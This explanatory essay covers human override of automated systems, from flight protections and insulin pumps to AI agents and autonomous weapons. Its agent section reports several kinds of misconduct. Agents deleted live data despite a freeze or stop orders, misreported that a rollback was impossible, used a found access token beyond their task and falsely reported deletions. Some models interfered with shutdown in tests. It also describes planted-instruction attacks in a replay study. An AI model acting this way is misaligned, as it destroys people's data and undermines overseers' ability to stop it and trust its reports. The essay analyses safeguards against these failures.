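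Hard limits also depend on correct data. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air-data units began sending false spikes in the angle of attack. The flight computers compared three sources, and when they detected a spike they used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that this method was flawed because the computers could accept another spike as real if it was present when the 1.2 seconds ended. On flight 72, they did so and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening.

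The captain pulled back at once. At first the aircraft did not respond, but he regained control within seconds. It had dropped 650 feet, and a few minutes later it dropped another 400. The two dives injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Of all those injured, 12 were seriously hurt. Many were thrown against the ceiling. The crew's intervention saved the aircraft, but most of the injuries happened as the first dive began, too early for any override to prevent them. Airbus changed the algorithm. The investigators knew of no other such case in over 28 million flight hours by A330s and A340s.

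Comparing three sensors does not help if two fail in the same way. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at similar positions after take-off from Bilbao, so the computers rejected the third, which was correct. The aircraft's automatic protection then pitched it down, and it lost about 4,000 feet. The crew levelled it and later disabled the protection by switching off an air-data unit. They had time to find that solution because they were at cruising height, whereas the Ethiopian crew had no comparable margin of height or time.

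The opposite danger is that the protection disappears when pilots need it. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, an A330 over the Atlantic. The computers returned control to the pilots and turned off the stall protection. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. According to the NTSB, French investigators found that the failure messages had not helped the crew diagnose the problem quickly. Pilots who rely on a protection need to know at once when it no longer applies.

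### Fighters that recover without the pilot

In some emergencies, nobody can act. A fighter pilot in a hard turn can lose consciousness as blood drains from the brain, and needs many seconds to recover. If the aircraft is diving, the pilot does not have enough time left to notice the danger, so the timing condition fails however good the controls are.

The US Air Force introduced the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 in 2014 and later on the F-35. The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery immediately, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When almost no margin remains, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g. The pilot can override the manoeuvre while it is in progress, and the system returns control to the pilot afterwards.

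The late start protects the pilot's authority. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that pulled up too early would disrupt their missions and encourage them to turn it off. The designers therefore set the system to act only after an alert pilot would normally have responded. They also gave avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way higher priority than preventing collisions.

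In May 2016 a student pilot blacked out during training over Arizona. His F-16 dived at more than 600 knots while his instructor told him to recover. The system pulled the aircraft up, and the student regained consciousness and landed. By 2021, the Air Force and its partners credited the system with saving at least 10 F-16s and 11 pilots. These figures are more convincing than most estimates of lives saved because investigators can reconstruct each flight and show that the aircraft was seconds from the ground.

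The system and MCAS both move the controls without the pilot's approval, but their errors have different consequences. An unnecessary 5 g pull-up is unpleasant and could injure an unprepared pilot or spoil an attack. However, it takes the aircraft away from the ground, lasts only a few seconds and can be overridden by the pilot. The original MCAS pushed the aircraft towards the ground and could do so again five seconds after each correction by the pilot. The published totals count the system's rescues but not its unwanted pull-ups, so they measure its benefits better than its harms.

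## Automated insulin delivery: stopping a dose that cannot be taken back

Automated insulin delivery systems measure a person's glucose, calculate how much insulin they need and deliver it through a pump, day and night. Most users have type 1 diabetes and make little or no insulin. Too much insulin causes low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to confusion, seizures or death. Too little causes high glucose and can lead within hours to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Insulin already delivered keeps working for hours after someone stops the pump, whereas an F-16 pilot who overrides an unwanted pull-up regains control of the aircraft at once.

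### The loop and the user's controls

A sensor under the skin estimates glucose, typically every five minutes. An algorithm predicts how glucose will change and raises, lowers or suspends the pump's background flow of insulin. Some algorithms also deliver larger single doses to correct high glucose. The sensor then measures the effect, and the cycle repeats. Most systems are "hybrid", meaning the user still has to announce meals, because food raises glucose faster than insulin from a pump can lower it.

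| Control | What it does | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend delivery | Stops further insulin | Remove insulin already delivered |
| Leave automatic mode | Returns the pump to a preset rate and the user's own doses | Respond to changes in glucose |
| Change the target | Makes later dosing more or less cautious | Weaken earlier doses |
| Announce a meal | Gives insulin before the sensor detects the food | Cancel the dose if the user then doesn't eat |
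| Give a dose | Adds insulin on the user's judgement | Take the dose back |

The Omnipod 5, a widely used insulin pump, has a manual and an automated mode, according to its clearance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA (2025)). Its "Activity" setting for exercise reduces insulin delivery and raises the glucose target to 150 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), according to a clearance summary on the website of the software firm Innolitics. Users benefit most if they turn it on well before they exercise, because it can't weaken insulin that is already working.

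Manufacturers lock other settings while the algorithm runs. Tandem's Control-IQ assumes that insulin acts for five hours, and the user cannot shorten that time. On Beta Bionics' iLet, the user enters a body weight, picks one of three glucose targets and describes each meal as usual, smaller or larger. The user cannot set a background insulin rate or order a dose in units.

There are good safety reasons for such locks. If a user set the insulin duration too short, the software would not count some insulin that was still working and would recommend too much. Having fewer settings also means fewer combinations to test and fewer chances for mistakes. But the locks leave users fewer ways to act on information the algorithm lacks, such as that they are coming down with flu.

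### Why stopping is not reversing

The figures below illustrate the principle and are not treatment advice. Suppose a pump gives 3 units of insulin in error, the action of insulin fades evenly over four hours, and each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL in total. After one hour, a quarter of the dose has acted:

remaining insulin = 3 × (1 − 1/4) = 2.25 units

further fall = 2.25 × 50 = 112.5 mg/dL

If glucose is now 160, it will fall toward about 48 unless the person eats. Doctors consider a level below 70 low and one below 54 serious. Suspending the pump at this point removes none of the 2.25 units.

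Suspension does offset part of the error, because it withholds the background insulin that would have come next. Suppose the background rate is 0.5 units an hour, just enough to hold glucose steady. In the first hour of suspension, the missing insulin raises glucose by only about 3 mg/dL, while the wrong dose lowers it by about 38 mg/dL. After three hours, the suspension has raised glucose by about 28 mg/dL, so it ends near 76 mg/dL instead of 48. With an error of 6 units, the same 28 mg/dL would offset only an eighth of the remaining fall.

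Sugar works faster, as does an injection of glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Both compensate for the dose without removing it.

The person therefore has two deadlines. A pump that delivers 1.5 units a minute gives the 3 units in two minutes, so an override has to come before then. The person has longer to compensate. If glucose falls by 37.5 mg/dL an hour from 160, it reaches 70 after 2.4 hours. That is plenty of time for someone who is awake and watching the display, but a sleeping person has to rely on an alarm.

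### Limits, early suspension and fallback

Since nobody can retrieve a dose, most of the protection must come before delivery. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), a non-binding guide for manufacturers, recommends considering limits on how much a device delivers and how quickly it changes the rate. One suggested limit covers the total amount over time, including any drug the body has not yet responded to. In the example above, the software would have to count the 2.25 units before adding more. Control-IQ also limits its automatic corrections to one an hour and gives only 60% of the calculated dose, which leaves a margin for sensor or prediction errors.

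Predictive suspension stops insulin delivery before glucose is low, because a suspension has almost no effect in its first hour. The FDA's *Product Classification* describes controllers that temporarily suspend insulin and then resume it at specified thresholds, so the user does not have to end the suspension. The controls may be in a separate product. Medtronic's predictive low-glucose software has no user interface, according to the FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026), and users manage its settings and alerts through a compatible pump or a phone app.

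Alarms are harder to design for automatic systems than for manual ones. The FDA guidance warns that a device can hold a reading steady by changing the treatment, so a patient can get worse without setting off the usual alarm. If an infection makes someone resistant to insulin, for example, a pump may deliver twice the normal amount while glucose looks fine. The guidance therefore recommends showing how much drug the device has delivered and telling the user when it has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching its goal.

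A fallback mode is the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic operation. The guidance suggests that if a sensor disconnects, a device could notify the user and continue treatment at a preset level. The Omnipod 5 does this after 20 minutes without sensor data. According to Innolitics, it then gives no more than the preprogrammed background rate and returns to full automation when it receives a valid reading. This is a reasonable fallback for insulin, because stopping completely or continuing to dose on old data could cause serious harm. But a preset rate cannot adjust for a meal or a run, so the user has to make those decisions. The guidance recommends that manufacturers allow for the user's reaction time and verify that users can do what the fallback requires.

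### What the rules require

The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets the binding American requirements, called "special controls," for software that calculates insulin doses and commands a connected pump. Manufacturers must show that treatment stays safe when the connection to a sensor or pump fails and when it returns. They must also run a human factors study showing that intended users can operate the device safely. The controller must record its commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections, and whether anyone acknowledged the alarms. It may work only with sensors and pumps cleared for this purpose, unless the FDA accepts an alternative.

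None of these controls expressly requires that a user be able to override a dose. The American rule starts from safe treatment, rather than from the overseer's powers as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does, and it leaves the manufacturer to justify which user controls it provides. This approach suits insulin better in one respect, because a stop button with no fallback could injure someone. But it gives users no general right to a control that the manufacturer has locked.

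IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), known as IEC 60601-1-10, is an international standard that covers closed-loop devices more broadly, including ventilators and anaesthesia machines. It sets requirements for developing controllers that use measurements from a patient to adjust that patient's condition, with clauses on usability, alarms, logging and disturbances. The FDA refers manufacturers to the standard's provisions on fallback modes. The standard applies to neural networks as well as simpler controllers, and notes that classical methods of validating software may not be sufficient for every clinical condition. In its own guidance, the FDA does not aim to give specific recommendations on machine-learning algorithms, whose errors are the hardest to predict, and asks manufacturers to discuss such designs with the agency.

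### Recalls in which the safeguard was the fault

When the FDA authorised the first of these controllers in 2019, it warned that wrong or delayed dosing could still occur, MobiHealthNews reported. Recent recalls confirm the risk, and several involve features meant to protect the user.

In February 2025, Tandem began correcting a software defect that made its pumps misread glucose trends after a gap in sensor data, which could lead to too much or too little insulin, according to the FDA. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* describes another software defect that could trigger an unexpected automatic correction dose. RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026* (2025) lists August 2025 as the start of that recall and 122,958 units as its size. A user who noticed the extra dose after delivery could only monitor their glucose and eat.

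The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump* (2026) describes software that could delay readings from one type of sensor and then switch the pump to its fallback, dosing without the sensor. The recall covered 1,080 pumps. In this mode, the pump still gave background insulin and any meal doses the user requested, but it would not correct high glucose, or reduce or suspend insulin for low glucose, unless the user entered blood glucose readings by hand. Falling back to a preset rate protects people only if they know that automatic correction has ended and have another way to measure their glucose.

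Manual entry of blood glucose can fail too. MiniMed's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026) warned users that the 780G pump might not respond correctly to a blood glucose value they entered when the sensor reading was beyond limits. People usually check by hand because they doubt the sensor, so this fault could block their correction when they most need it.

In other cases, a pump stopped delivering insulin when it should have continued. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* (2025) gave its most serious classification to a software fault in the Tandem Mobi. The pump could wrongly detect a motor problem, which stopped insulin delivery and halted communication, according to MedTech Dive. People operate the Mobi with a smartphone, so the fault could also leave them unable to control the pump. Tandem had reported four serious injuries by early November 2025.

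A later Mobi recall involved far more injuries. Some pumps falsely detected blockages and suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted treatment. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem by 28 October 2026. Calculating an injury rate would require knowing how many people used the affected pumps and for how long.

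Suspending insulin makes sense when the blockage is real, because the pump cannot deliver properly and the user has to replace the tubing. After a false alarm, suspension leaves the user without insulin until they act, and someone who sleeps through the alarm cannot override the suspension. The designers needed to weigh false stops as seriously as missed blockages. Repeated false alarms are also dangerous because users may learn to dismiss real ones.

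### The Spanish regulator's pump

The Spanish guide to Article 14 uses a hypothetical insulin pump as an example, which is high-risk because it is a medical device. AESIA wants a doctor to validate or adjust each proposed dose, using the patient's blood readings, before the patient fills the pump with that amount and administers it. The guide advises against fully automatic action that a person can reverse later, because the effects on a patient may be difficult to undo.

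That reasoning holds for insulin, but requiring a doctor to approve each adjustment is impractical in a closed loop. A system that adjusts insulin every five minutes does so 288 times a day. A doctor with 50 such patients would have to approve 14,400 adjustments a day, or ten a minute around the clock. Waiting for approval could also leave a patient without a dose they needed. The procedure is much better suited to a planned daily injection.

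AESIA's material is inconsistent on this point. In a companion guide on the AI Act's definitions, AESIA (2025) describes the same pump as predicting a trend and delivering insulin automatically. A doctor could oversee that version by approving the target and maximum dose in advance and reviewing the records afterward, while the patient would supervise from hour to hour. This arrangement is easier to defend under Article 14's requirement of proportionate oversight than requiring a signature for every dose.

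Other parts of the example apply well to real pumps. The AESIA guide calls for the system to explain doses to patients in plain language, and for training for patients as well as doctors, with special attention to new software versions. Its forced-error test for doctors uses a wrong dose based on abnormal blood values. Manufacturers could give patients a similar test in a simulator, where the pump falls back to its preset rate and the patient has to notice. For an insulin user, the plan for continuing service after deactivation has to include another supply of insulin and a way to deliver it.

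### Systems that need less from the user

Automating more of insulin delivery leaves fewer decisions for a tired or distracted person to get wrong. In a 2025 trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Kudva and colleagues randomly assigned 319 adults with type 2 diabetes to use the automated Control-IQ+ system or keep their usual way of taking insulin for 13 weeks. Both groups had glucose sensors. The share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 48% to 64% with the automated system, and from 51% to 52% without it. One person in the automated group had severe hypoglycaemia.

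The trial is good evidence that automatic adjustment helps, but it didn't test whether people can stop announcing meals. A smaller Cambridge trial from 2023 tested a system that needed no meal announcements in 26 adults with poorly controlled type 1 diabetes. Over eight weeks, they spent 50% of the time in range, against 36% with an ordinary pump and sensor. This was a large improvement but still short of the usual goal of more than 70%. An algorithm that detects a meal only when glucose rises responds late, and if it compensates with a large dose, it risks causing low glucose a few hours afterwards.

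Adding glucagon would let the algorithm counteract excess insulin it had already delivered. In a Dutch study published in 2024, people who used a pump with both hormones for a year raised their time in range from about 56% to 80%. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attention participants received. A second hormone also means a second supply that can run out or become blocked.

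### When the user's override does the harm

User control can itself be dangerous, and the most common example is a second dose given too soon. Using the same simplified figures, a person with a glucose of 260 and a target of 110 needs 150 ÷ 50 = 3 units. An hour later glucose has fallen only to about 222, and the person, worried that the dose has not worked, calculates another from the display: 112.5 ÷ 50 = 2.25 units. But 2.25 units of the first dose are still active and will bring glucose to 110 unaided, so the correct second dose is zero. Taking the extra 2.25 units would, by the same calculation, lower glucose to zero, so the person would become dangerously ill well before the insulin ran out.

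This is a false override, because the person replaces a correct decision to wait with a wrong dose. Injecting with an insulin pen makes the error worse, because the algorithm won't account for the injection unless the user records it. The FDA guidance recommends that a device returning to automatic mode prompt the user for any treatment given while that mode was off, so that it can still apply its safety limits.

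Removing manual dosing would prevent some of these errors and cause others. A user may know that a meal is coming, that the tubing has leaked or that the sensor is wrong, and the recalls show that automatic dosing sometimes fails for hours. The recall figures cannot show which danger is greater, because they count device faults and leave out most user mistakes.

A better design makes it harder, but still possible, to take more insulin than the pump recommends. The pump can show the insulin still active in the body beside the dose button, subtract it from the recommended dose, and prompt the user to confirm anything larger. Reducing insulin should take fewer steps than adding it, since a dose cannot be removed from the body once delivered. But a suspension needs an end time and an alarm that gets louder, because someone who stops the pump at bedtime could develop ketoacidosis overnight.

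## AI agents that delete or send: designing actions that can be undone

An AI agent with access to a company's systems can delete a database or send a thousand emails within seconds. Stopping the agent does not bring the data back, just as suspending an insulin pump does not remove the insulin it has already delivered. But unlike the insulin dose, the deletion can be reversed exactly if someone kept a copy of the data that the agent could not also delete. Engineers have to arrange for that copy before the agent starts work.

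### Three deletions and an unwanted email

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building software. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to live systems. The freeze was evidently only an instruction to the agent, because nothing in the platform blocked the command.

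The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. This was false, and he recovered the data manually. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reverses database changes. After an error, people should check the platform's records for what they can recover, because the agent may be wrong about that too. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between test and live databases, better rollback, and work on a planning-only mode that would keep the agent away from live code.

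Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, had a similar experience in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an agent that ran on her Mac mini and took instructions through a chat app. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. In posts collected by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Yue wrote that this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. In compaction, the software condenses the earlier conversation to make room, and the condensed version no longer contained her instruction.

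Yue sent four messages from her phone over three minutes, including "Stop don't do anything", while the agent kept issuing commands to move old mail to the trash. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent stopped only when she ended all the processes on the computer. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Mail services usually keep trashed messages for a few weeks, so she may have been able to restore them, but the reports don't confirm this.

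In April 2026 an agent working for the software company PocketOS deleted the company's live database with a single command. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and found an access token, a kind of digital key, in a file on the user's machine. Railway, the hosting company, published an account of the incident by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. A customer who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API, the interface that software uses, took effect at once. The same command also hid the backups, and the most recent copy PocketOS could still use was three months old.

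Railway recovered the data. It keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not a customer asks for them. In *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway support thread about a deletion earlier that month, staff had told another customer that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. The PocketOS recovery suggests that "permanent" meant customers could not undo a deletion, though Railway might be able to. Railway now delays deletions through both routes by 48 hours and also delays the deletion of backups.

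An agent can't take back a message once it is sent. On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, co-creator of the Go programming language, received an unsolicited thank-you email from an agent in AI Village, a public experiment. The agents' goal was to do random acts of kindness, and two of them sent 35 thank-you emails on the first day, according to an AI-written summary by AI Digest. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reproduces Pike's furious response. The harm was small, but the agent couldn't have undone it by apologizing, because an apology would have been another unwanted message.

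### A stop outside the model

Yue's messages went to the same model that was deleting her mail, so they could work only if the model acted on them, whereas ending the processes did not depend on the model. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, which is another reason to put the stop outside the model. An outside stop can end the agent's process, cancel its access token or suspend its account at the mail service. Cancelling the token helps when nobody can quickly reach the machine running the agent, although tasks the agent has already handed to another service may continue.

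An outside stop still has to come in time. If an agent deletes one email a second, it deletes 180 during a three-minute delay. PocketOS lost its database in one request, which left practically no time to intervene, so a stop button could not have helped.

### Why undoing an agent's work is harder than undoing an edit

Undo is easy in a text editor because one program records every change to one document, and usually only one person is editing it. An agent rarely works under these conditions.

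An agent's actions are harder to undo when they depend on each other. Suppose an agent mistakenly changes a price list, issues 40 invoices at the new prices and enters those invoices in the accounts. Restoring the old price list doesn't correct the invoices or the accounts. Whoever undoes the work needs a record of which actions relied on the mistaken one.

Undoing an agent's action can also erase work that other people have done since. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested this with small artificial files that an agent edited and a second writer then changed. Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work in all eight cases. Merging the versions preserved it in the four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, both edits affected the same line, and the merge procedure left the decision to a person.

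The researchers found a similar problem with Git, a tool programmers use to keep successive versions of their files. When a colleague had added a version after the agent's, the usual command for undoing the latest version removed the colleague's from the project's current history and left the agent's in place. These cases show that a system can return exactly to its earlier state and still lose someone's work. The researchers chose them to expose weaknesses, so the results do not measure how often recovery fails in practice.

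A further problem is that outside services may keep no earlier copy, or none that the agent's owner can use. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's whole long-term memory at every change and lets a user return to an earlier version by describing it in ordinary language. The system does not undo effects on outside services. If a user resets the agent's memory to Monday, the agent has no record of an email it sent on Tuesday and may send it again. The owner therefore needs a log of outside actions that stays intact when the memory is reset.

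Research on agents has largely neglected reversal. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that carry memories, permissions or unfinished tasks from one session to the next. Only 27 of the works (6%) included any form of rollback, the rarest capability in the survey, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 only restore an agent's internal memory, so even fewer deal with a payment or deletion that has already taken effect. These figures cover research, not commercial products. Some products, like Railway's website, already had an undo function, but agents could bypass it.

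### Classes of reversibility

Designers can sort an agent's actions by how far people could undo them, and use this to decide which ones the agent may take alone. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes, while Waghmare and Sufi use five levels, R0 to R4. The two schemes correspond roughly as follows.

| Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | What recovery requires | Waghmare and Sufi's suggested rule |
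|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action only reads | Act alone |
| Reversible | R1, restorable | Putting the earlier state back exactly | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | R2, compensable | A further action at a limited, known cost, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| No separate class | R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or outside body, or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
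| Irreversible | R4, irreversible | No action is enough, as when unique data has no backup | Never act alone |

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for R1. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. All the data from the PocketOS deletion came back, but only Railway could restore it, so the deletion was not R1 by this test and fits R3 better.

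Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, but Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as R4. The stricter R4 label is the better default. A correction can repair a wrong meeting time but not the disclosure of a customer's medical history, and a rule based only on the "send" command would apply equally to both.

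Zhai and colleagues use their classes to analyse what happens when a user changes a request while the agent is working. They define the cost of adapting as:

cost of adapting = cost of compensation + cost of abandoned work

If the agent has already taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new request, no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensation. If the conflicting action was irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new request at all. Both limits follow almost directly from the definitions. For example, a more capable model cannot reduce the cancellation fee on a ticket the agent has already bought, but the airline can remove the fee by offering free cancellation. Better planning helps only before the agent acts, for example by leaving irreversible steps until last.

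The paper also proposes limiting the abandoned work by returning the agent to the point just before its first action that conflicts with the user's change. Suppose an agent planning an event books a venue at step 5, and the user changes the city after step 9. The method keeps steps 1 to 4, whereas starting again would discard all nine. In an experiment with simulated tools and 1,008 runs of a language model, the method produced results about as good as a full restart and wasted roughly a fifteenth as many steps. But it can undo too much. Because it reverses everything after step 4, it would also cancel a booking made at step 7 for a photographer who could work in either city.

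### Testing the five levels

Waghmare and Sufi assigned levels to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They labelled 333 tools R0, which means the tools change nothing. Of the 203 tools that can change something, they labelled more than half (115) R4, or irreversible. A program looks up the level of each action the agent proposes and asks for approval if the level is R2 or above. It treats any action it does not recognise as R4.

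The researchers tested the program by replaying records of 2,158 earlier runs by one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and noting where the program would have asked for approval. In some runs, the agent read material in which an attacker had planted instructions. These attacks succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them. The program would have paused before all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that lets the agent read freely but requires approval before it writes anything would have paused before 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, the program would have asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than under the simpler rule.

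This comparison provides little evidence about the value of the levels themselves. The program caught all 11 additional cases because it treated a web visit as a possible data leak once the agent had read something private. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, the program also caught only 18. A developer could probably get much of the same benefit by adding a rule about web visits to the simpler system. A replay also cannot show whether a person would have refused the harmful action when asked.

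The labels are uncertain. Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance and gave 148 ratings, mostly by approving suggestions in batches. Only 75 matched the original labels, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. This is weak agreement, especially for a coauthor. Some differences arose over whether to count side effects, such as an automatic notification that outsiders might see.

A single label may also be wrong for some settings. When the researchers closed a browser tab and reopened it, text they had typed into a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox, but in Safari only if the page had saved it. With a more elaborate text editor, unsaved work was lost in all three browsers. An organisation therefore has to test recovery on its own systems before it relies on a label to let an agent act alone.

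### From preview to approval

A preview shows a person what an agent will do before it happens. The agent works out its changes with read-only access, then lists the affected records, new values and recipients. Railway's version, called staged changes, lets users discard individual changes before applying the rest. Once the person approves, the system must carry out exactly the actions on the approved list. If the agent plans again after approval, it may do something nobody has reviewed.

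A snapshot is a copy of the affected data that the system saves before the change. Waghmare and Sufi require confirmation that the copy exists, and if saving fails, the action returns to its stricter level. The copy should be in storage that the agent's token cannot reach, and staff should practise restoring from it. Snapshots also need an expiry date, because they preserve personal data that an organisation may have to erase.

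Delayed execution gives people time to cancel an action that would otherwise be final. The system can hide a record immediately and erase it later, or hold an email in an outbox before sending it. At Railway, a delay increased the time to intervene from almost zero to 48 hours. But a deletion at six on Friday evening would then become final at six on Sunday evening, possibly before anyone returned to work. A delay should therefore last long enough for someone to notice the mistake.

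When a system can't restore the earlier state, designers can prepare a compensating action. Zhai and colleagues trace this idea to the "saga", a method database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. Engineers split a long task into steps and write a counter-step for each, such as cancelling a booking that an earlier step made. If a step fails, the system runs the counter-steps for the completed steps, usually in reverse order.

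Compensating for an agent's mistake can create work for people who never agreed to do it. Willison discusses an experiment in which an AI agent managed a café and, after making mistakes, often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change orders. A designer who counts only the cancellation fee would miss the time the suppliers spent handling these emails.

An agent should need approval only for actions that remain irreversible despite these measures. The system should enforce this requirement through permissions, because an instruction to ask first can disappear, as Yue's did. For example, the agent's token might allow it to draft emails but not send them, while a separate program sends them once a person approves. The approval request should state exactly what the agent will do, how many people the action will affect and why it can't be undone.

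After an agent acts, the system needs to check the result independently of the agent. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents' failures, found that agents sometimes reported that they had deleted confidential information when it was still accessible. In one case, an agent that had no tool for deleting an email disabled its whole email client. A narrow deletion tool with a tested undo function would have given it a less drastic option.

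### Cleaning up a customer database

Suppose a shop with 20,000 customer records asks an agent to merge duplicates, delete the records of customers who have bought nothing for three years, and notify those customers. The task could run as follows (the figures are invented).

1. **Preview:** The agent can only read at this stage. It proposes 600 merges of two records each and 1,400 deletions. The list groups the deletions by reason and shows that 200 of these customers have no order date at all. An employee looks up a few, finds that they buy in person and removes all 200 from the list.
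2. **Snapshot:** The system copies the 1,200 records due for merging and the 1,200 due for deletion, with their linked orders, to storage that the agent cannot change. An employee restores ten of them to a test database as a check.
3. **Delay:** The agent merges the duplicates and marks the 1,200 inactive customers as deleted. The system hides their records but will not erase them for 30 days.
4. **Approval:** The employee approves the text of the notification and the list of recipients. The email gives the date on which the shop will erase the account and explains how to object.
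5. **Gradual sending:** The outbox sends 100 emails an hour. After two and a half hours, a customer phones because the email greeted her by the wrong name. The employee stops the outbox with 250 emails sent and 950 still waiting.
6. **Compensation:** The shop sends a correction to the 250 people and fixes the remaining emails before sending them.

The emails are the only step that nobody can reverse, so the agent sends them after the preview has removed 200 mistaken deletions. It also sends them while the shop can still restore every record, so if 30 customers object, staff can restore their accounts in full. If the agent had erased the records before sending the emails, staff could not have restored those accounts.

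Now suppose on day 10 an employee discovers that one merge combined the records of a father and son who share a name and address. Since the merge, the son has changed his phone number and placed an order. Restoring the whole database would erase ten days of business for every customer, and restoring only the two old records would lose the new phone number. The employee instead uses the snapshot to separate the two records, then adds the new number and order to the son's. This works only because the system logged which records each merge combined.

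### Approval fatigue

The employee in this example made two main decisions, one about the list of changes and one about the emails. If the agent had asked before each merge, deletion and email, she would have faced 3,000 requests, which would have taken more than eight hours at ten seconds each. Few people would read the last request as carefully as the first. This loss of attention over repeated requests is called approval fatigue.

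In the harmless runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed, their program would have requested approval for more than one in five of the agent's actions. Of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. A user who keeps getting requests about harmless actions has good reason to stop reading them, and may then approve the rare harmful one.

Some users turn off permission requests. Willison describes a 2025 talk by the developer Armin Ronacher, who runs the coding agent Claude Code with a setting that skips them and says this makes him much more productive. One developer's account is not enough to establish how common this is, and there is little direct research on approval fatigue among users of agents. The risk depends on what the agent can access. Skipping requests may be reasonable in an isolated copy of a project with a full version history,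 but would be reckless on a machine that holds an access token for a live database.

Making more actions reversible should reduce how often an agent asks for approval, because it can safely take restorable actions without asking. But in the replay, saving copies before file changes removed only one of the 1,904 requests in harmless runs, because few actions met the conditions. It also removed 14 requests in runs with attacks. Those changes would have gone ahead without a person seeing them first, although the owner could have restored the files. The reduction would probably be larger in an office where agents mainly edit internal records.

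Grouping requests saves more time but makes each decision more important. If the shop's employee had approved all 1,400 deletions at a glance, she would have let 200 errors through. Sorting the list by the reason for each deletion made those errors visible, and she could also check a random sample from each group.

For compensable actions, a person can approve a budget in advance, for example by letting an agent spend up to £200 a week on cancellation fees. The limit has to apply to the total. An agent with a limit of £20 per cancellation and no weekly cap could make 500 cancellations and spend £10,000 without needing further approval.

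## Weapons: human judgement over the use of force

Nobody can reverse a lethal strike. Designers can require a person to approve a software agent's irreversible actions beforehand, but this rule is harder to apply to weapons because a missile defence crew, for example, may have only seconds to fire. US policy permits weapons that choose and attack targets without a further human decision. People are supposed to exercise their judgement earlier, when they design the weapon, set its limits and switch it on. Governments disagree about whether this earlier judgement is enough.

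### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The think tank CNAS notes in its annotated edition (2023) that the 2023 revision kept this phrase from the previous version. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the phrase ambiguous. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States defended the phrase's flexibility, arguing that no single level of judgement suits every weapon.

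The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator, though it sets no maximum for either. If the weapon cannot do this, it must end the attack or request further input from the operator. Its interface must show its status and give trained operators clear procedures to activate and deactivate its functions.

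Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the military fields them. The main exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they target equipment and not people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

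The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and explains how such a weapon can gain approval. This does not support a Pentagon official's claim, quoted in the news outlet NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

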